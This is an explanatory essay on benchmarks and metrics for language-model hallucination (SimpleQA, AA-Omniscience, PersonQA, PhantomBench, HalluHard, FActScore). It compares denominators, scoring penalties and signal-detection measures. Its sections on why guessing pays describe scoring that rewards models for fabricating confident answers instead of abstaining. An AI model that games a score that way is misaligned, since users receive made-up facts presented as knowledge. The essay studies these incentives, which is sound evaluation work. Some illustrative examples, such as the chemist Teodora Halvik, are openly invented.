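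A ChatGPT judge compares each reply with the reference answer. It grades a reply as correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with hedging, and as not attempted if it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. A reply that correctly names Wout Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored is graded incorrect. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the judge on two.

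*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and also filtered and revised them. The test adds a fourth grade, partially correct, for replies that are accurate but not at the right level of detail. For example, the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

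AA-Omniscience tells the model in its prompt that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. Its judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also grades hedged guesses more leniently than SimpleQA's judge does. One example in the judge's instructions is a reply that claims not to know who proposed a certain thought experiment, then adds that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The correct answer is Ginet, and the reply counts as not attempted.

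*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduces SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities and some wrong answers in its key. The team removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, corrected answers and set accepted ranges for numbers. They also graded each reply in a sample ten times to find where the old judge was inconsistent, then revised its instructions but kept the three grades. In one case where the grades varied, a model was asked about Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988, and replied that it could find no such player. That reply could pass as an abstention, but it also casts doubt on the existence of a real person, and none of the three grades records such an error.

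### Six measures and their denominators

Testers can compute quite different rates from the same grades. In the table, *c* counts correct answers, *p* partially correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *a* abstentions. SimpleQA has no partial grade, so *p* is zero for that test.

| Measure | Formula | What the denominator counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (SimpleQA's "overall correct") | *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | All questions |
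| Correct given attempted (SimpleQA) | *c* / (*c* + *i*) | Questions the model tried to answer |
| F-score (SimpleQA) | 2*c* / [(*c* + *i* + *a*) + (*c* + *i*)] | All questions plus attempted questions |
| Error rate | *i* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | All questions |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*) | Questions the model did not get right |
| AA-Omniscience net score | 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*) | All questions |

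The F-score is the harmonic mean of the first two measures, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. The net score adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each incorrect answer, and counts abstentions and partial answers as zero. It ranges from −100 to 100.

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the easiest of the six to misread because it is a share of the questions a model fails to get right, not of all questions. A model with an accuracy of 57 percent and a hallucination rate of 86 percent fails to get 43 percent of the questions right and gives wrong answers to 86 percent of those, or about 37 percent of all questions. Reporting that it hallucinates 86 percent of the time more than doubles the figure. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is about 20.

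This rate can also be low for a model that seldom answers, even if most of its answers are wrong. Wei and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, on SimpleQA. It declined 75.3 percent of the questions, got 5.1 percent right and got 19.6 percent wrong. About four out of five of its answers were wrong, but its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience's formula would be 21 percent, because the formula divides the wrong answers by all the questions it declined or got wrong. GPT-4o, which got 38.2 percent right and almost never declined, would have a rate of 98 percent.

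The net score handles such cases better, but a model that declined every question would still score zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. The model that declined most often still attempted 42 percent of the questions.

### Why guessing pays

Adam Kalai and his colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of scoring models encourages them to make things up. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it guesses 10 September, but it scores zero if it answers "I don't know". When accuracy is the only measure, guessing can raise the score and never lower it, so developers who compete on accuracy end up with models that guess.

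OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 52 percent. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses *k* points and an abstention earns nothing, a model whose answer has probability *q* of being right can expect *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points from giving it. That is more than zero when

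*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

Accuracy-only scoring sets *k*, the penalty for a wrong answer, at zero, so guessing never lowers a model's score. AA-Omniscience sets *k* at one, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50 percent likely to be correct. Wei and colleagues mention a penalty of nine points, which raises that threshold to 90 percent.

The F-score only partly removes the incentive to guess. A guess with probability *q* of being right adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, on average, 2*q* to its numerator, so it raises the score whenever *q* is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4 percent, so it would have gained from any guess with better than about one chance in five of being right. Wei and colleagues, who credit Kalai with pointing out the problem, say more cautiously that a model that performs below 50 percent should always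 guess if it is at least 50 percent sure. The effect is visible in their results. GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.4 against 35.0, even though it got 60.8 percent of the questions wrong and Claude only 36.1 percent. On net score, Claude would have been well ahead, at −7 against −23.

The arithmetic behind Kalai and colleagues' argument is hard to dispute, but the causal claim has less support. Comparing o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini shows that accuracy can hide a difference in errors. It doesn't show that accuracy-based scoring caused the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. Some tests already penalize errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these few have little effect beside hundreds that reward guessing, so they want the main benchmarks to change their scoring.

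AA-Omniscience applies the proposal to factual questions. Its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), also describes a limit to the proposal: when a model is writing a new software feature, an attempt that may fail can still be useful. There is also no single right penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues consider reducing theirs to half a point, which would make answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above one in three.

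Even with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model can raise its net score if it starts answering questions on which it is 60 percent sure, although it will get four in ten of them wrong. This may partly explain Claude Opus 5's results. According to The Decoder's article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, it scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent.

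### PersonQA and OpenAI's "hallucination rate"

PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test of facts about people. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had twice the hallucination rate of the older o1 on it. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of PersonQA as a set of questions and publicly available facts, and says that as far as he can tell OpenAI has shared no further details. Outsiders therefore can't check how well known the people are, what counts as an attempt, or what denominator the hallucination rate uses.

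OpenAI's results on SimpleQA suggest an answer to the last of these, that the hallucination rate is a share of all questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA hallucination rates of 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.75 for o4-mini, the same figures that Kalai and colleagues give as shares of all questions. If PersonQA works the same way, the published accuracy and hallucination rates, in the first two columns below, are enough to calculate the rest. All figures except the net scores are percentages.

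| Model | Right | Wrong | Wrong, of questions attempted | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 | 25 | 30 | 31 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 | 36 | 80 | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 57 | 75 | −12 |

On this reading, o1 left 37 percent of the questions unanswered and o3 left 8 percent. OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more true claims as well as more false ones. The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 25 percent for o1 to 36 percent for o3, a real deterioration but well short of a doubling. o4-mini looks worst by most measures, but o3 looks worst with the denominator AA-Omniscience uses.

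The same caution applies to newer OpenAI models. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking had an accuracy of 55 percent and what OpenAI calls a hallucination rate of 40 percent. Under Artificial Analysis's definition, the same results would give a hallucination rate of 89 percent.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39 percent, but had hallucination rates of 64 and 81 percent respectively. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26 percent, but its accuracy was 16 percent. It therefore answered more questions incorrectly, about 22 percent of the total, than correctly.

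Scores have risen a good deal since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. That change alone lowers most models' scores, so scores from the two versions are not comparable, and the rise since 2025 is, if anything, larger than it looks.

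Gemini 4 Carbon, the leading model on net score, gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but far fewer false ones. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, but its net score of 46 implies that it was wrong on about 22 percent of the questions, which makes its hallucination rate about 69 percent. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11 percent, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59 percent of the questions right and only 5 percent wrong. A related model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. Its accuracy can't be much above 48 percent, because it is not among the top three on net score.

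Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, showed the same split. It ranked first on both accuracy and the overall index but fifteenth on avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a closed-book run of AA-Omniscience. The two share the same underlying model, and Anthropic tested the Mythos version, which has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis' scale. Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, though within the margin of error, and all other Claude models scored lower. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, so models with nearly equal net scores can differ in how often they mislead a user.

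Anthropic's 57 and the 46 that Artificial Analysis gives Fable 5.1 do not necessarily conflict. Anthropic published its result before v1.1 removed the easy questions, and it used three grades instead of four, so it had to put partial answers under one of the other grades. It also used only the public questions, a tenth of the original set, but that probably matters little. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of v1.1 correlate at 0.991 and differ by 0.2 points on average, so there is no sign that developers have gained much by training on the public ones.

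Claude Mythos Preview had an accuracy of 70.2 percent on SimpleQA Verified, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for the model. When Haas and colleagues released the test in September 2025, the best result was an F-score of 55.6, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because accuracy and F-score are different measures, the difference between the two figures is only a rough sign of progress.

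### What "incorrect" puts together

One example in the instructions for AA-Omniscience's judge is a question about which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision. The answer is Faulkner County, and the example reply, Polk County, is incorrect.

As with Halvik's birth year, we can't tell from the wrong answer alone whether the model misremembered the county, took it from another Arkansas farm dispute or made it up. The question mentions Arkansas, so even a blind guess at one of the state's 75 counties would look well informed. The model loses one point in each case.

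Replies with no false detail can also get this grade. Another example in the instructions asks which version of NumPy, a software library, introduced a certain feature. The answer is 1.5.0, and the reply "1.5" is graded incorrect because it is incomplete. Faults in the answer key cause a few more such replies to be graded incorrect. SimpleQA's estimated rate of these faults is about 3 percent. That hardly matters for a model that is graded incorrect on 60 percent of the questions, but it could account for much of the apparent error of a model graded incorrect on 5 percent.

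Some test designers choose facts that were probably in a model's training data, which narrows the possible reasons for a wrong answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, which uses only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, so that failures are more likely to be failures of recall. SimpleQA doesn't require this but comes close, with Wikipedia as a source for about 3,500 of its questions. Calderon and colleagues found that recent large models had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts they tested, which supports the approach, at least for models of that size. But a model can train on a page without retaining every date on it. All these tests also favour questions that models tend to get wrong, which may well include more than the usual share of facts that the models never stored.

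### Near misses and wild errors

The size of an error may not show whether a model misremembered a fact or invented an answer. If a model is asked for the birth year of Teodora Halvik, the dye chemist born in 1887, an answer of 1888 can look like a slightly misremembered date, while 1720 can look like a guess from a model that knew nothing about her.

The grades are little help here because they record only whether an answer is close enough to accept. SimpleQA Verified accepts any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 for Lilongwe, Malawi. Haas and colleagues also found that the old judge graded inconsistently a reply that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify 180 stars an hour, when the answer key has 200. The instructions for AA-Omniscience's judge are inconsistent too, counting 100.2 million as correct when the key has 100 million but 28.1 million as only partially correct when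 the key has 28 million. An evaluator who wants to know how far off an answer is has to calculate it. This is possible for about half the questions in SimpleQA, since 32.8 percent of the answers are dates and 15.3 percent are numbers, but there is no obvious scale for people and places.

Even for dates, a small error is weaker evidence of misremembering than it seems. A model with no information about Halvik can still infer from the question that an industrial chemist probably lived in the industrial age. If it picks a year at random between 1841 and 1900, it will miss by ten years or less a third of the time, so an error of that size is almost no evidence that it had stored anything. It will miss by exactly one year about 3 percent of the time. Suppose that 30 percent of misrecalled years miss by exactly one year. A misrecalled year would then be nine times as likely as a fabricated one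 to have a one-year error. But if fabrications are nine times as common as misrecalls among the model's wrong answers, as they might be for people this obscure, a one-year error is equally likely to be either. The 30 percent is invented for illustration. To find the real figure, an evaluator would need a set of errors already sorted by another method, such as repeated questioning.

Many questions have an even narrower range of plausible answers. For example, SimpleQA Verified includes the question of how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra in the 2017–18 season. The answer is 25, and a college basketball team plays only about thirty games a season, so a wild guess will often be close.

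Large errors are not a reliable sign of fabrication either. Suppose Halvik was born in 1887 and her obituary appeared in 1951. A model that gives 1951 as her year of birth is 64 years off, but it learned that date from the right document. Confusing her with a namesake from another century would produce an even larger error. A single wrong digit can also produce a large error, such as 1787 instead of 1887.

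The distance between a model's answer and the correct one is most informative when the range of plausible answers is wide and the model's answer is very close. SimpleQA Verified includes the full birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, 24 June 1896. A model that picked a day at random from a sixty-year period would be off by exactly one day about once in 11,000 tries. If it answers 25 June 1896, it has therefore almost certainly learned something about his birth. It may even have correctly recalled a source that gives a different date.

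## Comparing answers on invented, rare and well-known names

A model should decline to answer any question about an invented name, so a low hallucination rate on such names may mean only that the model declines almost every question. To check this, a tester has to ask the same model the same questions about real names.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) shows how easily an instruction can produce a perfect score on a test where abstaining is always correct. One of its tests asks 100 questions from TruthfulQA, an older benchmark about common misconceptions, without supporting text, and counts a reply as correct if it begins with the word ABSTAIN. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini got full marks when the prompt told them to abstain if they had no evidence. On a separate set of 50 items, some of them answerable, the same instruction led both models to abstain on 10 percent of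 the answerable ones. The first test could not detect these unnecessary abstentions because it counted every abstention as correct.

### Selectivity in PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen call a model selective if it abstains more on nonexistent things than on real ones. To measure this, they took real terms and entities from the lists that had supplied the parts for PhantomBench's invented names. They chose common ones, with at least 500 exact matches in the Dolma text collection, and asked the usual questions about existence, meaning, date and place. They tested their six core models plus Gemini 2.5 Flash and OLMo-7B, which was trained on Dolma.

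Jung and Gonen plot each model's abstention rate on nonexistent concepts against its rate on common ones. A model that abstains equally often on both falls on the diagonal, and an ideal model, which abstains on every nonexistent concept and no common ones, sits in the top-left corner. Many of the eight models are near that corner. But the models that abstained most on nonexistent concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that a general tendency to abstain may account for part of their success. Llama 3.1 8B's hallucination rate of 7.3 percent is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model recognises invented names.

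Some of the apparently excessive caution may be harmless, though. Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort the abstentions into five kinds. The model might express uncertainty, assume a typing error and describe something similar, ask for context, break the name up and guess from its parts, or withhold the requested detail while treating the thing as real. This last kind made up a larger share of the abstentions on common concepts. For example, "Where was nuclear chemistry discovered?" has no single answer, and a model that says so has understood the question.

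### The over-claiming technique

Psychologists faced the same problem with people who exaggerate what they know. In a 1972 consumer survey, Phillips and Clancy asked people how familiar they were with items that did not exist, and added up the ratings. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues mixed invented items with real ones in *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003). Their questionnaire has 150 items in ten categories, including historical names, authors and characters, and consumer products. Three of the 15 items in each category are foils, plausible names of things that do not exist. People rate each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well").

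Paulhus and colleagues give two reasons not to score the foils alone. People who over-claim should also do so on real items, so a score based only on foils loses information. People who claim more foils also often claim more real items, which makes it hard to tell over-claiming from honest reports of knowledge.

Their solution comes from signal detection theory, a statistical method that separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. For a language model, let *H* be the share of real names that it treats as known, and *F* the share of nonexistent names that it treats as known. Then

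d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −[z(*H*) + z(*F*)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below its middle, so z(0.50) is 0. Likewise, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.05) is −1.645.

The formulas assume that every name produces some signal of familiarity. The signal is stronger on average for real names than for invented ones, and in both groups it varies along a normal curve of the same width. The respondent claims to know a name whenever its signal passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′, while c gives the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between them. A positive c means caution and a negative c means readiness to claim. (Paulhus and colleagues reverse the sign, so that a high score means over-claiming.)

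Consider three hypothetical models.

| Model | *H* | *F* | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | +0.70 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | +2.33 |

A test with only invented names would rank C first and A last, and A's hallucination rate would be eight times B's. But C doesn't distinguish real names from invented ones at all, while A and B distinguish them equally well. A answers on a weaker signal than B does. A would suit a librarian who checks every title anyway, while B would be safer for someone asking about medicines.

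The distinction also matters for judging remedies. An "I don't know" instruction eliminated Qwen 2.5 7B's hallucinations on SyntHal, but it may have raised the model's d′ or only its c, and a test without real names can't show which.

Because z(0) and z(1) are infinite, a model that accepts no invented names has no finite d′ until the tester adjusts the counts, commonly by adding 0.5 to each count of claims and 1 to each number of names. With that adjustment and equal numbers of real and invented names, the Gemma 2 models that refused every *HalluLens* question about medicines would get a d′ of zero for medicines.

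A simpler score is *H* − *F*. Paulhus and colleagues report that Stanovich and Cunningham used it in 1992 with a list of authors, half of them invented. This score is also a model's vertical distance above the diagonal in Jung and Gonen's plot. Models A and B both score 0.55. The two measures diverge when rates are near 0 or 1, because d′ gives more weight to differences there. A model with an *H* of 0.99 and an *F* of 0.44 also scores 0.55, but its d′ is 2.48.

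AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets with unanswerable or underspecified questions, instead uses precision, recall and F1, according to the Stanford AIMS Lab. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that were right, recall is the share of questions calling for abstention on which it abstained, and F1 combines the two. These measures also penalise a model that declines everything, but they depend on the mix of questions. With 100 invented names and 100 real ones, model B has the higher F1, 0.81 against 0.73 for A. With 900 real names instead of 100, A leads by 0.59 to 0.34, although neither model has changed. The mix does not affect d′, because it uses the two rates separately.

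### Over-claiming by language models

*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT scored perfectly on the original questionnaire the first two times. The researchers then abandoned the measure, which they had included to detect "faking good", as when a person claims to know a word like "choraline" because it sounds like chlorine.

The perfect scores are not very surprising. Paulhus and colleagues took their real items from *Cultural Literacy*, a book about what educated people are supposed to know, so nearly all of them will appear many times in the training data of a model trained on much of the web. A later model could also have learned some of the foils from the page of the questionnaire printed in their paper. To distinguish between current models, the test would need rare real names and newly invented foils.

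A bias score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Paulhus and colleagues treat over-claiming as a form of self-enhancement. In their preliminary study of 44 students, the bias score correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. For a model, c need only describe how strong a signal it takes to produce an answer. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) defends a similar approach to models' reports of confidence. It adapts the scales that clinicians use to detect people who answer a questionnaire in a fixed way regardless of its content. It argues that detecting such a pattern is the same statistical problem for people and models, and that a useful confidence signal need not come from introspection. It did not test familiarity with names, so it supports the general approach more than any particular use of c.

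### Whether the answers are right

A model can have a high *H* and a high d′ and still be wrong about most real names, because a name counts as known in *H* whenever the model gives some account of it, whether or not the account is true.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows how much this can conceal. It tests models on real entities and classifies each response as aligned with the entity's description, hallucinated or abstained. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both gave aligned responses 38.80 percent of the time. Llama hallucinated in 30.00 percent of its responses and Gemma in 58.67 percent, so Llama abstained about 31 percent of the time and Gemma less than 3 percent. Gemma's *H* would therefore be 0.97 and Llama's 0.69. This would make Gemma appear to know far more real entities, although its higher score comes entirely from hallucinated responses.

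Abstentions on real names must be interpreted with the same care. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-OSS 20B declined 55.93 percent of the questions, GPT-5 mini 49.67 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 49.40 percent. The paper presents these as examples of over-abstention, but a model is right to decline when it has no usable information, and a count of abstentions doesn't show how often that was the case. The ideal *H* is close to 1 for well-known names and lower for rare ones. Signal detection scores count an answer as correct whenever the name is real, so they penalise a model for rightly declining to describe a real person who was absent from its training text.

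A tester also cannot take *H* from one benchmark and *F* from another. GPT-OSS 20B treated only 44 percent of the real entities in *KGHaluBench* as known, but supplied locations for 80 percent of the invented ones in PhantomBench. These figures give a d′ of about −1, which would suggest that invented entities are more familiar to the model than real ones. Differences in the tests' wording and grading more likely explain the result.

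### Do invented names predict behaviour on rare ones?

Testers could avoid much of the work of finding obscure people and establishing facts about them if models treated rare names like invented ones. Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can serve as a proxy for rare ones. They collected rare concepts, with no more than 15 matches in Dolma, and compared abstention rates across 64 settings (four kinds of question, two datasets and eight models). Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those on rare concepts, but at only 0.322 with those on common ones. For most models, the five kinds of abstention also occurred in similar proportions on rare and invented concepts.

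Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, seem to find the opposite. Their main benchmark consists of long conversations with cited sources, but they also ran a controlled test with 350 short questions, in seven groups of 50. Three groups, on geography, history and science, mix questions about extremely obscure things with questions about fabricated ones. The other four cover fabricated artworks, niche artworks, fabricated research papers and niche research papers. The niche artworks, such as "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar, are by lesser-known artists who exhibit in local galleries, and the niche papers have fewer than 50 citations.

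Fabricated and niche items use the same question templates. For papers, these ask about the authors, their institution, the year, the journal and the DOI, a long identifier assigned to most published papers. In both subjects, models were more likely to abstain on fabricated items and more likely to hallucinate on niche ones. Fan and colleagues call the gap pronounced, but they show the rates only in a chart, without stating percentages. With 50 questions per group, a rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which is small enough to detect a large gap but not small differences between models.

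The gap in willingness to answer is probably larger than the gap in hallucinations. Every answer about a fabricated paper is a hallucination, but only incorrect answers about niche papers are, so the niche hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the models answered correctly.

The two groups are matched less closely than their shared templates suggest. Their names also differ, although Fan and colleagues write that only the type of knowledge varies. "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", one of the fabricated artworks, sounds more like a fantasy novel than "Surface 6" does, and a model may decline partly for that reason. Fan and colleagues cite Bang and colleagues for a similar observation, but that study gives only partial support, since GPT-4o accepted the study's invented Latin names for bacteria far more often than names that language models had generated. Models that decline to describe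 fabricated paintings may still describe fabrications that look more realistic.

### A correlation says nothing about level

The two results can both be true because a correlation measures whether two sets of rates rise and fall together. The correlation of 0.755 shows that settings with more abstention on invented concepts usually have more on rare ones. It would be the same if every abstention rate on rare concepts were 30 points lower.

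Signal detection explains how this could happen. Suppose that, compared with invented names, rare names produce a signal 1 standard deviation stronger and well-known names produce a signal 1.90 standard deviations stronger. With their thresholds from the earlier example, models A and B would treat the following shares of names as known.

| Model | Invented | Rare | Well-known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 77% | 95% |
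| B | 5% | 26% | 60% |

Model A answers more often than model B about both invented and rare names, which would make the two rates correlate across models. But each model answers far more often about rare names than about invented ones. A tester who used B's 5 percent rate for invented names to predict how often it answers questions about people like Teodora Halvik, the minor dye chemist, would underestimate by a factor of five.

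Along these lines, Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented name usually has no consistent trace in a model's training data, while a niche one often has some. A niche name therefore puts the model in what they call a "dangerous middle zone", where it has a chance of being right and so an incentive to guess. If Halvik's name appeared in one obituary in the training data, a model might recognise it well enough to answer without having stored her birth year. Bang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their results on invented businesses and events in moderately well-known places. Both explanations are untested, because neither team measured what the models had stored.

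The square of the correlation is 0.57, so even the best straight-line prediction of abstention on rare concepts from abstention on invented ones would leave 43 percent of the variation unexplained. The 64 settings are far from independent, because each of the eight models contributes eight of them. A few models that answer nearly everything, such as Gemma 3 12B, could produce much of the relationship through general willingness to answer, which is what c measures. The low correlation for common concepts doesn't rule this out, because most models seldom abstain on them, and rates that vary little tend to correlate weakly with anything else.

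Jung and Gonen also compared only abstention rates. They did not check whether the answers about rare concepts were true, so equal abstention rates would not have meant equal rates of fabrication. If a model answers half the questions about invented festivals and half the questions about rare ones, all its answers about the invented festivals are wrong, but some of its answers about the rare ones may be right.

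Other differences between the studies could affect the size of the gap. A paper with 40 citations may have its title on hundreds of web pages, far above PhantomBench's limit of 15 matches for a rare concept. Seven of the eight models Jung and Gonen compared are small and open, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues tested newer and mostly much larger systems, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which have probably retained more information about obscure names. A name that Llama 3.1 8B handles like an invented one may therefore be in the middle zone for GPT-5.2.

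Changes to a model can also affect the two kinds of name differently. GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with its thinking mode on, and Fan and colleagues note that the increase was especially large for niche items. A test with only invented names would have understated the improvement. The DeepSeek family showed the opposite trend.

Invented names are therefore a reasonable first way to compare how cautious models are, but a poor way to estimate how often a model makes things up about obscure real people. Estimating that requires real names with verified answers, and separate counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each group. Even these counts would not show whether models fabricate niche details or merely have difficulty recalling them precisely, which is the question Fan and colleagues began with. If their explanation is right, a model has usually stored something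 about the niche paintings it gets wrong, and some of its errors may be misrecalled dates or details borrowed from better-known artists.

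## Checking each claim in a long answer

A judge can check a one-line answer, such as a birth year, against an answer key. A model asked to describe a person usually writes a biography with dozens of details, and no key covers them all. Testers therefore split the biography into atomic claims and look up each one in reference text. This shows how much of the answer the reference supports, but not whether the model based the unsupported claims on any stored information.

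### From a biography to a score

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set out the design that later evaluations adapted. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the very obscure to the very well known, and gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each answer into short statements, each containing one piece of information, and human annotators corrected the list. Fact-checkers then compared each statement with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. Forty percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

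If an answer *y* contains *n* claims and the reference supports *S* of them, its score is

*f*(*y*) = *S* / *n*

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over all the answers in which it did not abstain. A biography with ten claims counts as much as one with sixty. The published figures show that irrelevant claims remain in *n*, so they lower the score.

InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5 percent. ChatGPT's score fell from 80 percent to 16 percent as the people it wrote about became more obscure. All three systems also did worse towards the end of a biography, where the details are usually less well known and can build on earlier errors. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the answers and agreed on 88 to 96 percent of the claims, depending on the system.

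Labelling one biography by hand cost about four dollars, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. To check a claim, it retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a judge model whether the claim is true. This requires first matching the name to the right page, a step known as entity linking. Min and colleagues already had the match because they picked people from Wikidata entries that link to Wikipedia.

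### Later versions and recent results

LongFact, a set of prompts from 2024, extends the method to other kinds of objects and to broad concepts. Its checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), replaces the fixed reference with a search engine. As Bang and colleagues describe it, SAFE uses GPT-3.5 as the judge and Google for the searches. It also rewards answers for containing enough information. If *S* claims are supported and *N* are not, then

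precision = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall at *K* = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. *K* stands for the number of supported facts that a reader would want.

*FactAlign* (2024) reran SAFE with Wikipedia in place of Google. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, so using the cheaper reference made little difference. This may not hold for obscure people, because a language model wrote LongFact's questions, and they probably favour subjects that models and Wikipedia both cover well.

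*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps the original's two steps, splitting and checking, and its three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. An open version is useful because OpenAI has withdrawn the model that did the splitting in the 2023 experiments, so nobody can rerun them exactly.

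OpenAI used prompts from both LongFact and FActScore to test GPT-5 in August 2025. Its model o3 listed the factual claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a web browser and marked each one true, false or unsure. With and without web access, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. The "unsure" label improves on the original design because it separates refuted claims from those the grader could not settle.

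In November 2025, VentureBeat reported that xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 2.97 percent on FActScore, down from 9.89 percent for earlier versions. This must be an error rate, since a model with only 3 percent of its claims supported would be nearly useless. That implies about 97 percent of claims were supported, which is comparable with ChatGPT's 58 percent from 2023 only if xAI asked about the same people, used the same judge and treated abstentions the same way.

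### What "not supported" covers

FActScore counts a claim as not supported if Wikipedia contradicts it or contains no evidence for it. Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims from Perplexity. A passage in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. For example, Perplexity dated the fighter Glover Teixeira's American citizenship to 2023 instead of 2020. Annotators had inferred that another seven were wrong because Wikipedia did not mention what they claimed. Perplexity listed *Cleopatra* among the actress Julia Faye's films, but neither one's Wikipedia page mentions the other. The remaining ten were subjective statements, annotation mistakes, an irrelevant claim and an inconsistency within Wikipedia.

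The label "irrelevant" can hide errors too. When asked about John Estes, one system described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. The annotators labelled all four claims in its sentence irrelevant, which doesn't show that the system had confused two people.

To see what a finer set of labels would add, suppose a model writes this about Teodora Halvik, the minor dye chemist:

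*Teodora Halvik (1878–1951) was an industrial chemist. She published papers on dyes, worked for a textile firm in Ghent and patented a violet dye in 1911. She kept bees and taught evening classes. In 1926 she won the Oskelund Medal, an award for dye chemistry. She made important contributions to her field.*

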